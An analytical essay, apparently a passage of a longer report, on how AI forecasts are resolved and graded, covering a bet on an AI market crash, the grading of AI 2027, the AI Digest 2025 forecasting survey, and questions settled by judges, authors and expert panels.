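Abramovitch and Remmelt disagreed about Y Combinator, a well-known program for new companies, because they had different expectations of how a crash would unfold. Abramovitch thought its staff would notice a change early and act on it. Remmelt considered it the center of AI hype and expected it to be the last to give way. He also thought it was already choosing companies for summer 2025, so the figures for that group would not reflect a later crash.

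They settled on revenue, because three prominent companies had public figures. A crash would require at least two of the following:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-center revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

These criteria fit Remmelt's view badly. He expected a crash by 2029, most plausibly because investors would tire of the companies' losses, and he thought most customers might keep paying for subscriptions. This confused a reader, because the criteria implied that revenue would have to fall by at least half. Remmelt agreed that the criteria were "rather indirect" and said they were a compromise, made partly because he had asked for long odds. He later lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about one in eight, which implied an expected loss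 of $1,250, but he still thought a crash fairly likely.

Early in 2026, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* calculated that Remmelt could no longer win the bet. OpenAI had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025 and, on a cautious estimate, another $3.3 billion in the first two months of 2026. Anthropic had also passed its threshold for both years. Remmelt needed two criteria to win, and only the Nvidia one was still open. Abramovitch agreed and wrote that he had asked Remmelt for payment.

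The revenue figures are strong evidence that customers kept paying, which Remmelt had half expected, but much weaker evidence against a collapse in investment by 2029. Still, the choice of metric probably didn't change the winner here. One threshold discussed was an Anthropic valuation below $30 billion, and in February 2026 the company announced one of $380 billion.

### Grading AI 2027

Forecasters who make many predictions at once must also choose how to combine the results into a grade. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how AI could reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. They included many numbers because they found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague". In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, graded its predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They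 estimated a pace for each quantity, where 100% means progress matched the scenario's pace and 50% means it was half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65%.

The results behind that figure varied widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
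- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, while the scenario had leading companies reaching it in June.
- Computing power was mostly on schedule, though perhaps not for the largest training run.
- Uplift, which is how much AI speeds up research on AI software, was far behind.
- METR's time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, was either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on which version of the prediction counts.

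Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Treating all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The results differ because seven of the predictions were about computing power. In a hypothetical example where those seven were at 95% and the other eight, spread over four categories, were at 55%, averaging the 15 predictions gives 74%, while averaging the five categories gives 63%.

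AI Futures Project preferred the categories because the main uncertainty is how capable a system a given amount of computing power will produce, and other measures track capability directly. This is a good reason, but it is also an opinion about AI, and it affects the dates. The scenario's takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, spans 2027, or about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those figures become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it runs from roughly mid-2027 to mid-2028.

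The individual grades also depended on choices, such as which version of a forecast to measure against. The graph of time horizons that the team originally shared contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against that graph, and at 104% when measured against a central run of the model behind it. Readers who relied on the graph could reasonably insist on 66%, since the graph was the forecast they saw.

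*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) used a SWE-bench Verified score of 82% from the end of September and called the scenario's prediction of 85% "remarkably close". The scenario predicted a rise of 13 percentage points, of which 19% had occurred if measured by an earlier score of 74.5%, and 77% if measured by the 82% score. Some of the difference between the two scores comes from the later date. Much of the rest may come from the testing method, since models at the time scored several points higher when they could make many attempts in parallel.

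Uplift got the worst grade, 17%, largely because the forecasters revised their estimate of the starting point. Suppose they thought AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.20 in early 2025 and predicted 1.40 by December, but later decided that the true figures were 1.05 and 1.25. The factor rose by 0.20, as they predicted, but measured from their original starting point it rose by only 0.05, a quarter of the prediction. One of the authors wrote in the comments that this "arguably" graded the scenario "unfairly harshly" (AI Futures Project). The grade is unfairly harsh as a measure of the speed of progress, but not as a measure of how well the forecasters understood AI in April 2025.

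The average left out much of the scenario. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that the grading is rigorous for benchmarks and revenue, but that nobody can grade claims about whether a model shares its developers' goals until something goes badly wrong. This is a large omission for a scenario about the danger of losing control of AI, though adding an arbitrary number for alignment would hardly improve the grade.

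By July 2026, the team estimated the overall pace at about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of roughly 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, depending on the metrics and the averaging method. Some of the increase presumably reflects faster progress, but they had also changed what they were grading. They dropped the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power, and graded uplift from public and internal models separately.

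The team's biggest miss in the new grading was on public salience, meaning how much attention the public pays to AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, yet AI seemed to them much more salient than a year earlier, so they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. They may well be right, but forecasters are much more likely to question a survey that contradicts them than one that agrees with them. To the team's credit, they reported the miss anyway.

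To predict when AI will automate coding, Lifland and colleagues now give the most weight to coding uplift, although they call METR's time horizon "more measurable". They chose uplift because they have a better idea of what level of it would amount to automation. However, the current level of uplift is very uncertain. A METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, figures METR thought too low, while Anthropic's own staff gave an average of 4 in a survey in April 2026.

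The latest evidence on pace is even harder for outsiders to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a November METR report for which four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded from scores on well-specified tests that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so readers can't recalculate the pace using different tests, though they can for much of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo has since said that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, seems likely in 2027 "after all".

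### Making the choice in public

The best reply to all this is that critics can at least dispute a published metric. The graders released their predictions, their averaging method and a spreadsheet of results, so people were able to challenge the 65%. Someone who forecasts that AGI talk will become "less common" also has to choose a period and a threshold eventually. If he waits until he judges the forecast, he will already know which choices would make him right.

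Leaving the metric unstated also means that critics must supply their own. Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to make this prediction more precise before disputing it, and its author gave the more precise version about a 6% chance. Anthropic could reasonably say that it had meant something else.

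Publication helps most when it comes before the outcome and the forecaster can't revise the wording. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, meets both conditions and gives a reason for each verdict. Its authors still grade their own predictions, and they warn readers to be suspicious of the "partial" verdicts. Of ten predictions from 2025, they counted two hits, five partials and three misses. The success rate is 20% if partials count for nothing, 45% if they count as half and 70% if they count in full. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades an essay that predicted AGI by 2027, also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

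Having opponents agree on the metric is a good defense against thresholds that favor one side. Its main weakness, as the crash bet shows, is that they may settle on a number that neither objects to but that one considers nearly irrelevant. They can reduce this risk by writing down, before they bet, what each would conclude from a "yes" and from a "no". Remmelt would have had to write that a "no" on revenue would hardly change his mind about investment.

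An outside question writer has no stake in the answer, but she still has to guess what the forecaster meant, and she may prefer whatever is easiest to resolve. Survey organizers make the same kind of judgement when they choose topics. It helps if the forecaster can comment on the wording before giving a probability, provided he can't set the threshold.

Reporting several wordings together is probably the most useful safeguard, because it shows how much the choice matters. For Toews's prediction, a forecaster could publish separate probabilities for the yearly average, the December comparison and a count of news articles, and commit to reporting all three results. With the invented search data, readers would see a "yes" for the year and a "no" for December, and know that the answer depends on the period. The news count would help because a move from search engines to chatbots could lower both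 search measures even if people were just as interested in AGI.

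## One survey of AI forecasts followed from question to result

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI to the public, asked people to forecast eleven figures and ratings for the end of 2025. The organizers published the questions in advance and the answers a year later, so outsiders can see what happened to each kind of proxy during that year.

### The respondents and the questions

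Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) write in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they wanted to track the main signs of progress in what might be a pivotal year, when many people were asking whether AI had stopped advancing. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and all its questions were optional. After filtering, the data covered 421 respondents, mostly people who followed AI Digest on X or read its newsletter.

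The respondents were an unusual group. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

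The questions reflected a similar outlook. In an analysis of the results written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, Epoch AI describes the topics as tracking "something akin to an 'AI 2027 worldview'", in which AI takes over AI research, its abilities surge and humanity faces a range of new dangers. Five of the eleven questions were about benchmarks related to AI research, and four were about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. None was about jobs or how many businesses use AI. Someone who expected AI to spread slowly through the economy would probably have chosen different questions.

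The table gives the results. For the risk ratings, the forecast is the probability that OpenAI would report the higher level.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
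| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity rating | Low | 60% for medium | Yes |
| OpenAI's rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | Medium | 30% for high | Yes |
| OpenAI's persuasion rating | Medium | 40% for high | Not resolved |
| OpenAI's model autonomy rating | Low | 65% for medium | Yes |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
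| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

### Benchmark results that needed a decision

The forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect partly by luck. In December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, when the previous best was 2%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast from before the announcement was about 30 percentage points too low, and the median from after it about 10 points too high. Combining the two groups gave a figure within one point of the result. OpenAI measured the starting score of 24% itself, whereas Epoch AI, which measured the final score of 40.7%, never got o3 above 18.7%.

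The RE-Bench question was about the average over all seven problems, but the winning 1.13 came from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five. If the model had scored 0 on the other two, its average over all seven would have been 0.81. If the missing problems were the two with the highest possible scores, and it had achieved those scores, the average would have been 1.53. Neither extreme is likely, but four of the six answer ranges in Manifold's prediction market on the same question, *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7*, include scores between 0.81 and 1.53. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini if tested. Without a score on all seven problems, a strict resolver would have had to annul the question.

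OSWorld caused a different problem, because its operators keep changing it. An update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks, and about a tenth of them rely on live data from the web. Epoch AI first gave the result as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the error of the median forecast from 6.3 points to 12.6. The revision also moved the score just past the 72.4% that computer science students had scored on the original tasks, so the answer to a question about whether AI would match those students could have changed from "no" to "yes" after it seemed settled.

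Binksmith and colleagues excluded OpenAI's reported score of 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified because they understood it as the best of five attempts. A programmer fixing a real bug can't see the hidden tests, and so can't use them to pick the best of five fixes. They allowed repeated attempts on RE-Bench, where the human testers could see their scores as they worked. This distinction is sensible, but some respondents still reasoned from a starting score of about 72% and others from 55%.

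The respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI found slightly puzzling. It doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because it estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. OpenAI's later audit implied about 16%, which makes faulty problems a more plausible explanation.

### Forecasting what companies will publish

The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. The survey materials gave 35% as the best score so far, but the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured o1, an OpenAI model, at 45%. The organizers didn't know about that test when they wrote the question.

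The forecasters' explanations reveal another cause. Many expected developers to avoid publishing a high score on a cybersecurity test, because it would suggest the model was good at cyberattacks and bring the developer under more scrutiny. They were therefore predicting what companies would disclose as well as what models could do. For example, a forecaster who gives a 70% chance that some model could reach 75%, and a 60% chance that anyone would publish that score if it did, should give a 42% chance that such a score is published. If she is wrong, her 42% doesn't show whether she misjudged the models or the companies.

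In the end Anthropic published a score for Claude Opus 4.5. The question called for all 40 tasks. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra notes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic had rebuilt only 39, of which the model solved 32. The missing task hardly matters here, because the score on all 40 would have been 80% if the model had failed it and 82.5% if it had passed.

OpenAI's risk ratings depend even more on the company, since it runs the tests, sets the levels and can change the scale. In April 2025, it replaced the rules behind all four questions. Two had already resolved "yes" because OpenAI had rated its Deep Research system medium for cybersecurity and its o3-mini model medium for autonomy. The new rules had no category for persuasion, so there was no longer a persuasion rating to check.

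In May, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the CBRN question would resolve as ambiguous because the new rules covered only biological and chemical dangers and tracked them differently. The question eventually resolved as "yes". According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard for a high rating, which included giving people with basic training enough help to create a CBRN threat.

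That decision affects how good the forecasters look. Treating the median forecasts as one person's, and counting CBRN as "yes", gives a Brier score of

(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3 = 0.26

over the three resolved ratings, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Without CBRN, the average is 0.14, which is quite good. Counting it seems closer to what the question's authors meant, but they made the final choice after the rules had changed and the evidence had come in.

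### Revenue from an old starting point

The revenue question covered only companies whose main business was AI. Binksmith and colleagues left out Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon because it would be hard to separate their AI income from their other income. After xAI acquired the social network X, the organizers had to separate xAI's AI income from its other income too.

The $4.7 billion starting figure was a larger problem. Its main component, OpenAI's revenue, was from August 2024 and four months out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the total was about $6.4 billion at the end of December. The median forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times the figure respondents saw. If they had applied the same multiple to $6.4 billion, they would have predicted $21.8 billion, so the old figure may account for about 40% of their error. The rest came from expecting revenue to grow too slowly.

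Some respondents may also have misread the question. It concerned annualized revenue in December, not the total for the year, which is much lower for a fast-growing company. Cotra, who came third in the survey, realized afterward that she had made this mistake. Her forecast of about $17 billion was close to the companies' total revenue for 2025. But she thinks she had multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate, in which case the misreading did not affect her forecast. Among the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and two to the full year. The other 22 did not make clear which they meant.

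### The most important problem

Each month the polling company Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing the country today?" People answer in their own words and can name more than one problem. The forecasting question used the share of answers that Gallup classifies as "advancement of computers/technology".

This measure is very insensitive to concern about AI. Someone who worries about AI every day but worries more about prices may never mention it. In April 2025, only 2% of Americans named education, crime or race relations, and 1% named terrorism or abortion. In a poll of 1,000 people, the rise from about 0.4% to 0.625% would be a change from four people to six, which could easily happen by chance in a single month.

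The wording also did not specify the period. The 0.625% is an average over several months, and Epoch AI notes that the exact figure depends on which months are included. Cotra gives 1% for December alone. Both figures are well below the forecast of 2%, so the ambiguity did not matter this time. She calls the measure "awkward" and would prefer to know how high AI ranks among the issues people care about, but she isn't aware of a regular poll that measures this.

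### A resolver who also forecasts

Lifland helped write the questions, chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved, and he also entered his own forecasts. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, he says he had committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard because of this double role.

Because he was anonymous, he could gain no public credit from a generous decision. But he could still know which answer would suit his own forecast, and his anonymity made it harder for outsiders to check whether his decisions favored him. His colleagues Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo competed under their own names and came 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. The decisions mattered beyond the leaderboard because Manifold's matching markets used AI Digest's answers to settle bets.

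There is no sign that Lifland misused the role, and the reasons for each resolution are public. Still, the CBRN question shows how much discretion he had. He could have locked in his forecasts and let someone who hadn't entered resolve any disputed question.

### Were benchmarks easier to forecast?

Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks but had mixed results on risk ratings and real-world effects. How strongly the figures support this depends on how one measures the errors. Benchmark scores have a maximum and revenue doesn't, so comparing a miss of seven points with a miss of $14 billion is not very meaningful.

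One alternative is to divide the change that forecasters expected by the change that occurred, so that a perfect forecast scores 100%. The median forecast scores 98% for FrontierMath, 94% for RE-Bench, 127% for SWE-bench Verified, 74% for OSWorld and 57% for Cybench. The revenue forecast scores 44% in dollars. But people usually think of revenue growth in multiples, so a logarithmic scale, which treats each doubling as an equal step, may be more suitable. On that scale it scores 66%, which is better than Cybench and not far behind OSWorld. The poll was the only clear outlier, since respondents expected about seven times the increase that occurred.

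Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of these ranges did, compared with 73% for the poll and 58% for revenue. By this standard, respondents were more overconfident about Cybench than about public opinion. Each percentage depends on a single outcome, however many people gave a range.

Epoch AI suggests that respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer. That is plausible in general, but it doesn't explain the revenue forecasts very well. The question page listed OpenAI's annualized revenue as $1.3 billion in October 2023 and $3.6 billion in August 2024, and Anthropic's as $100 million in September 2023 and a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024. If both companies had kept growing at those rates until December 2025, their combined revenue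 would have been about $25 billion. Respondents had enough data to get much closer to $30.4 billion than they did, though expecting some slowdown was reasonable. They had less data on FrontierMath, which was less than two months old when o3 made its first published scores obsolete.

Some of the pattern may be due to who responded, since people who follow AI closely and expect it to advance quickly had a good chance of being right about benchmarks in a year of rapid progress. Benchmarks are not easy for everyone to forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute puts similar questions to a panel of experts, whose median forecast for the best score on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 was 14%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that recent results suggest the panel was substantially underestimating progress.

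Being able to revise a forecast also matters. On Metaculus, where people could update throughout 2025, *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) reached an estimate of $29.8 billion, very close to the result. The estimate on the RE-Bench question, *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* (2024), was 0.933, further off than the survey's 1.1. This pattern is the opposite of the survey's, but it is weak evidence because only 13 and 16 people took part in the two questions.

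The survey covered one year and included only two numerical questions about the world outside AI testing, which is too little to establish that real-world effects are harder to predict. Respondents expected too little revenue and too much public concern, so no single correction would have fixed both forecasts.

The results are even weaker evidence about when AI will match people. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it earlier, but the difference was small enough to be chance. AI Futures Project remarks that the world would "naively" seem to be on track for 2030, since the respondents were about right on benchmarks and 2030 was their median date for human-level AI. But as with Lifland and Erdil, people can predict similar scores and disagree about what the scores mean.

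### The 2026 survey

The organizers ran a second survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. According to AI Futures Project, it covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift (how much AI speeds up AI research). The list does not include OpenAI's risk ratings, which were the subject of the one question in the first survey that could not be answered.

Some of the new questions depend less on any single test. One is about an index that combines 37 benchmarks, and Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* reproduces that question's rules. Lifland, who is again the resolver, uses the latest official scores if Epoch AI revises the index. If the scores no longer mean the same thing, he may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous.

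Another question concerns how quickly METR's time horizon doubles. The resolver takes the models that set a record in the preceding 12 months and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their time horizons. The doubling time is

ln 2 / slope.

If time horizons rose steadily from 5 hours to 20 over a year, for example, the doubling time would be six months. Because the calculation uses several models, one lucky result matters less than it would in a question about the highest time horizon. In a comment on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, one trader calculated a doubling time of 3.7 months from the records up to the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

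However, METR may struggle to provide the later measurements. Cotra, who has since joined METR, pointed out in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour time horizon accurately. The rules allow an updated set of tasks if it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty. They also let the resolver decide whether to include a 2026 model that METR tests after the year ends. These clauses make the question more likely to have an answer, but they also make that answer depend more on Lifland's judgment.

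For public opinion, one of the new questions uses a YouGov poll that asks whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The measure is the percentage who say the benefits are greater minus the percentage who say the drawbacks are. According to Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, the last result was −11 points. This measure captures the views of far more people than the few who name technology as the country's biggest problem, though it measures approval instead of attention. A question about whether Americans view AI favorably could resolve either way depending on the pollster, since Cotra cites polling by David Shor in which optimists about AI outnumbered pessimists by about 4.4 points. The YouGov question accepts two wordings and resolves as ambiguous if nobody runs a comparable poll in the second half of 2026.

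Early figures suggest that forecasters may have underestimated revenue again. Cotra's median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 was $110 billion. By August, the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic alone had grown from $30 billion to $105 billion, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Cotra had also predicted that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She wrote ten months before the deadline, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), that she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

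Cotra made ten other forecasts for 2026 in ordinary language, without a benchmark or an index. One was that AI would probably still be unable to write a paper from scratch that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. By the summer she had decided that this forecast was wrong, but she admits in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that the answer was "a bit more ambiguous than I assumed".

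## Asking about the thing itself and letting a judge decide

An alternative to using a proxy is to ask about the target in plain words and let somebody judge the answer. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum considered this when it ran a forecast about surrenders in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. It wanted to know whether the conflict there was easing, and it cited Tetlock's trade-off between rigor and relevance to explain why it didn't "just ask that directly".

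Even so, direct questions have the advantage of keeping their meaning when vocabulary changes. If "AGI" fell out of use, a judge would notice that people were still discussing the idea under another name.

A judge can also respond to events that nobody foresaw. Polymarket ran a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, using maps from the Institute for the Study of War to settle it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that a few hours before the deadline, the map wrongly showed the town under Russian control. The market resolved "yes", the supposed advance disappeared from the map, and the institute called the update "unapproved". A judge free to consider whether Russian troops actually held the town would have said no. Such a judge would also be unlikely to count a government takeover of Ford as the nationalization of an AI lab.

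Finally, a direct question can be about what was possible, even if nobody did it. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program could teach itself to play the board game Othello better than any human. The methods behind AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, would very plausibly have been enough. If nobody built the Othello version, a strict question would resolve "no", but experts could still judge that the technology existed.

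### Forecasting the judge

The cost is that a forecaster's score depends on the verdict, so she has to predict the judge as well as the world. Let a be the chance that the judge says yes when the target hasn't happened, and b the chance that the judge says no when it has. Then

P(yes) = P(T) × (1 − b) + (1 − P(T)) × a.

Suppose a target has a 10% chance of happening, and the judge wrongly says yes in 5% of the cases where it didn't happen and wrongly says no in 20% of the cases where it did. In 1,000 such questions, the target happens about 100 times, and the judge says yes to 80 of those. The judge also says yes to 45 of the other 900 by mistake. The chance of a yes verdict is therefore 12.5% rather than 10%, and 45 of the 125 yes verdicts, or 36%, are wrong.

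A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% should therefore report 12.5%. The distortion is small, but the judge's errors also add noise to everyone's score. The judge gets 65 of the 1,000 questions wrong, so a forecaster who knew every true answer and reported only 0% or 100% would average a Brier score of 0.065 instead of 0.

False alarms are a much bigger problem for unlikely events. With the same judge, about 6% of yes verdicts are wrong when the event has a 50% chance of happening, but 86% are wrong when it has a 1% chance.

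This example assumes that the question has a correct answer, which the judge could get wrong. But two sensible people could disagree about whether AI hype has faded without either being mistaken. For a question like that, forecasters mainly need to know whose opinion will decide the answer.

### Authors who grade themselves

Manifold's market on whether talk of AGI will become less common in 2026 depends on Toews's own judgment. The market's creator promises to accept his decision "even if I or others disagree". Toews graded his 2025 list at the end of that year, so he will probably grade his 2026 list around the end of December.

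In February 2026, traders gave "yes" a 63% chance, but they may have given the prediction itself a different chance of being true. If they expected Toews to mark all of his true predictions as correct, but also 30% of his false ones, a price of 63% would imply only a 47% chance that talk of AGI would fade.

Toews's earlier verdicts give some idea of how he judges. In *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*, Toews (2025) was strict both where he had set a number and where he hadn't. He had predicted that robotaxis would win a double-digit share of ride-hailing in at least five major American cities. Waymo had 24% in San Francisco, 16% in Phoenix and 13% in Los Angeles, but only 8% in Austin and 6% in Atlanta, so he marked the prediction wrong. He had also predicted, more vaguely, a first "real AI safety incident". Anthropic had reported that hackers used its model Claude to carry out a cyberattack,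 but he didn't count this because people had set the model's goals.

He graded some of his other predictions more generously. He decided he had been right that a falling-out between Donald Trump and Elon Musk would have meaningful consequences for AI, though he admitted that assessing the consequences "requires some speculation". He also gave himself credit for predicting major progress on AI systems that build better AI systems, even though he wrote that nobody had yet got this to work. Both verdicts are defensible, but a stricter judge could easily have reversed them.

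How a judge scores half-right predictions can matter just as much. State of AI Report has graded 59 of its own forecasts since 2018, with a hit rate of 53%, or 66% with partial credit. Partial credit therefore adds about eight hits. If each partial success counts as half a hit, about 16 forecasts were partly right, and counting them in full would raise the rate to about 80%.

Some of these forecasts needed little judgement, such as the one that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. The forecast that an open-source model would beat OpenAI's o1 "across a range of reasoning benchmarks" needed more, because the graders had to decide how many benchmarks counted as a range.

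### A question writer's impression

The person who writes a question often also judges it. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini has published a set of questions about the future of AI. One is whether people will regularly believe an AI system's answer even when it seems unreasonable, because they assume that the system "knows best". Under its criteria, the judge will go "mostly on 'vibes'", answering yes if people treat AI systems as mostly infallible oracles and no if they are generally suspicious of them.

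Carlini's examples make the idea fairly clear, probably more so than a poll threshold would. Drivers follow Google Maps even when the route looks too long, and a chess grandmaster who is puzzled by a computer's move assumes there is a good reason for it. Another example is whether people would believe an AI system or Wikipedia if the two disagreed about a fact. But the criteria don't cover the many cases in between, such as when people trust AI about recipes but doubt it about medicine.

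Manifold's *Will people regularly trust AI systems to "know best"* copies the question from Carlini's website. One version of the page shows three traders and probabilities that rise from 28% for the start of 2026 to 73% for the start of 2030. It isn't obvious whether the "I" who will judge the outcome on vibes is Carlini or the person who opened the market, which matters because the outcome depends entirely on the judge's impression.

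A judge can use a number for part of a verdict. The journalist Kevin Roose opened the market *Will Google mostly catch up to OpenAI in LLM quality* on a prediction by Casey Newton, his co-host on the podcast Hard Fork. A "yes" required Google's best language model to be roughly equivalent to OpenAI's best public one at the end of 2024, and Google's products to have cut into ChatGPT's share of the consumer chatbot market.

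Roose accepted the first condition because a Google model topped Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard based on visitors' votes. For the second, he used his own judgement and decided that Google had not cut into ChatGPT's share "appreciably" and that AI summaries in Google's search results didn't count, so the market resolved "no".

Several of the roughly 800 traders were unhappy. One argued that Google's Gemini app had more than 50 million downloads in Google's app store, compared with more than 100 million for ChatGPT, so it must have taken some of the market. Another replied that both apps were free and that downloads might have little to do with sales. A third said that Gemini's share had fallen from 17% to 13% during the year. The traders had also argued about whether Google had to draw level, as "neutralize ChatGPT's lead" in the title suggested, or only gain some ground. One sold his shares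 because the wording was unclear.

Roose's verdict seems reasonable, but he added "appreciably" after people had bet on criteria that didn't include it. He could have prevented much of the argument by answering questions in the comments while the market was open, or by naming the market-share figures he planned to consult.

### An opponent's admission

In February 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, recorded a disagreement about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it a probability of about 8%, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. An existing challenge required developers to release the AI publicly before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" because it could lead to a "no" even if the capability existed.

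The Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In early 2025, traders disagreed about whether a new OpenAI model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems. One said the result should count if the model had never seen the problems, while another pointed out that the AI had to exist before the contest. Christiano then wrote that he would consider only the 2025 Olympiad and an AI built before it. His decision settled the dispute, but it also removed one way he could lose.

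AI systems won gold at the 2025 Olympiad, as Planned Obsolescence notes, though none solved problem 6. Christiano's 8% forecast of a gold medal gives a Brier score of 0.85 and Yudkowsky's 16% gives 0.71, both very poor scores. Christiano's 4% forecast that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually number 6, scored much better. The market resolved on 9 December, more than four months after the contest.

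The rule was weaker than it looks because it accepted an acknowledgement from either man, including Yudkowsky, who had given the event the higher probability. Requiring the loser's admission would fix that, but the loser could then refuse to give it. One trader worried that one of them would concede he was wrong by the letter but claim to be right "in spirit". A question about a gold medal leaves little room for that claim, much less than a question about a fading mood would.

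### Panels and councils

Several judges should make fewer random mistakes than one. Suppose three judges each have the 5% and 20% error rates from the earlier example, err independently and decide by majority. Their majority verdict is wrongly yes 0.7% of the time and wrongly no 10.4% of the time. If the target has a 10% chance of being met, 7% of their yes verdicts are wrong, compared with 36% for a single judge. But if all three misunderstand the question in the same way, the majority is no better than a single judge.

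The Forecasting Research Institute relies on a much larger group for its question about AGI. It asks members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely it is that more than half of the panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The definition requires a commercially available system that:

- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job;
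- costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives this an 80% chance and, if it happens, expects it in 2050. Superforecasters also give it 80%, and their median year is 2047.

Nobody could test an AI system in every occupation, so a panel is a sensible way to weigh incomplete evidence. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes LEAP as a three-year survey, so somebody would have to reconvene the panel or choose new members for a verdict in 2050, and that choice could decide the answer. For now, the question is more useful for recording what people expect than for scoring their forecasts.

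Forecasts of a panel's opinion are also easy to misread. Another LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for actual progress. The experts' average for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a probability. But that average could come from experts who were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", which would then have no chance of winning the vote, or from experts who saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose it. One of the researchers defended the original presentation, arguing that they can reward people for correctly predicting a future vote. After criticism, the institute changed the wording to say that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario.

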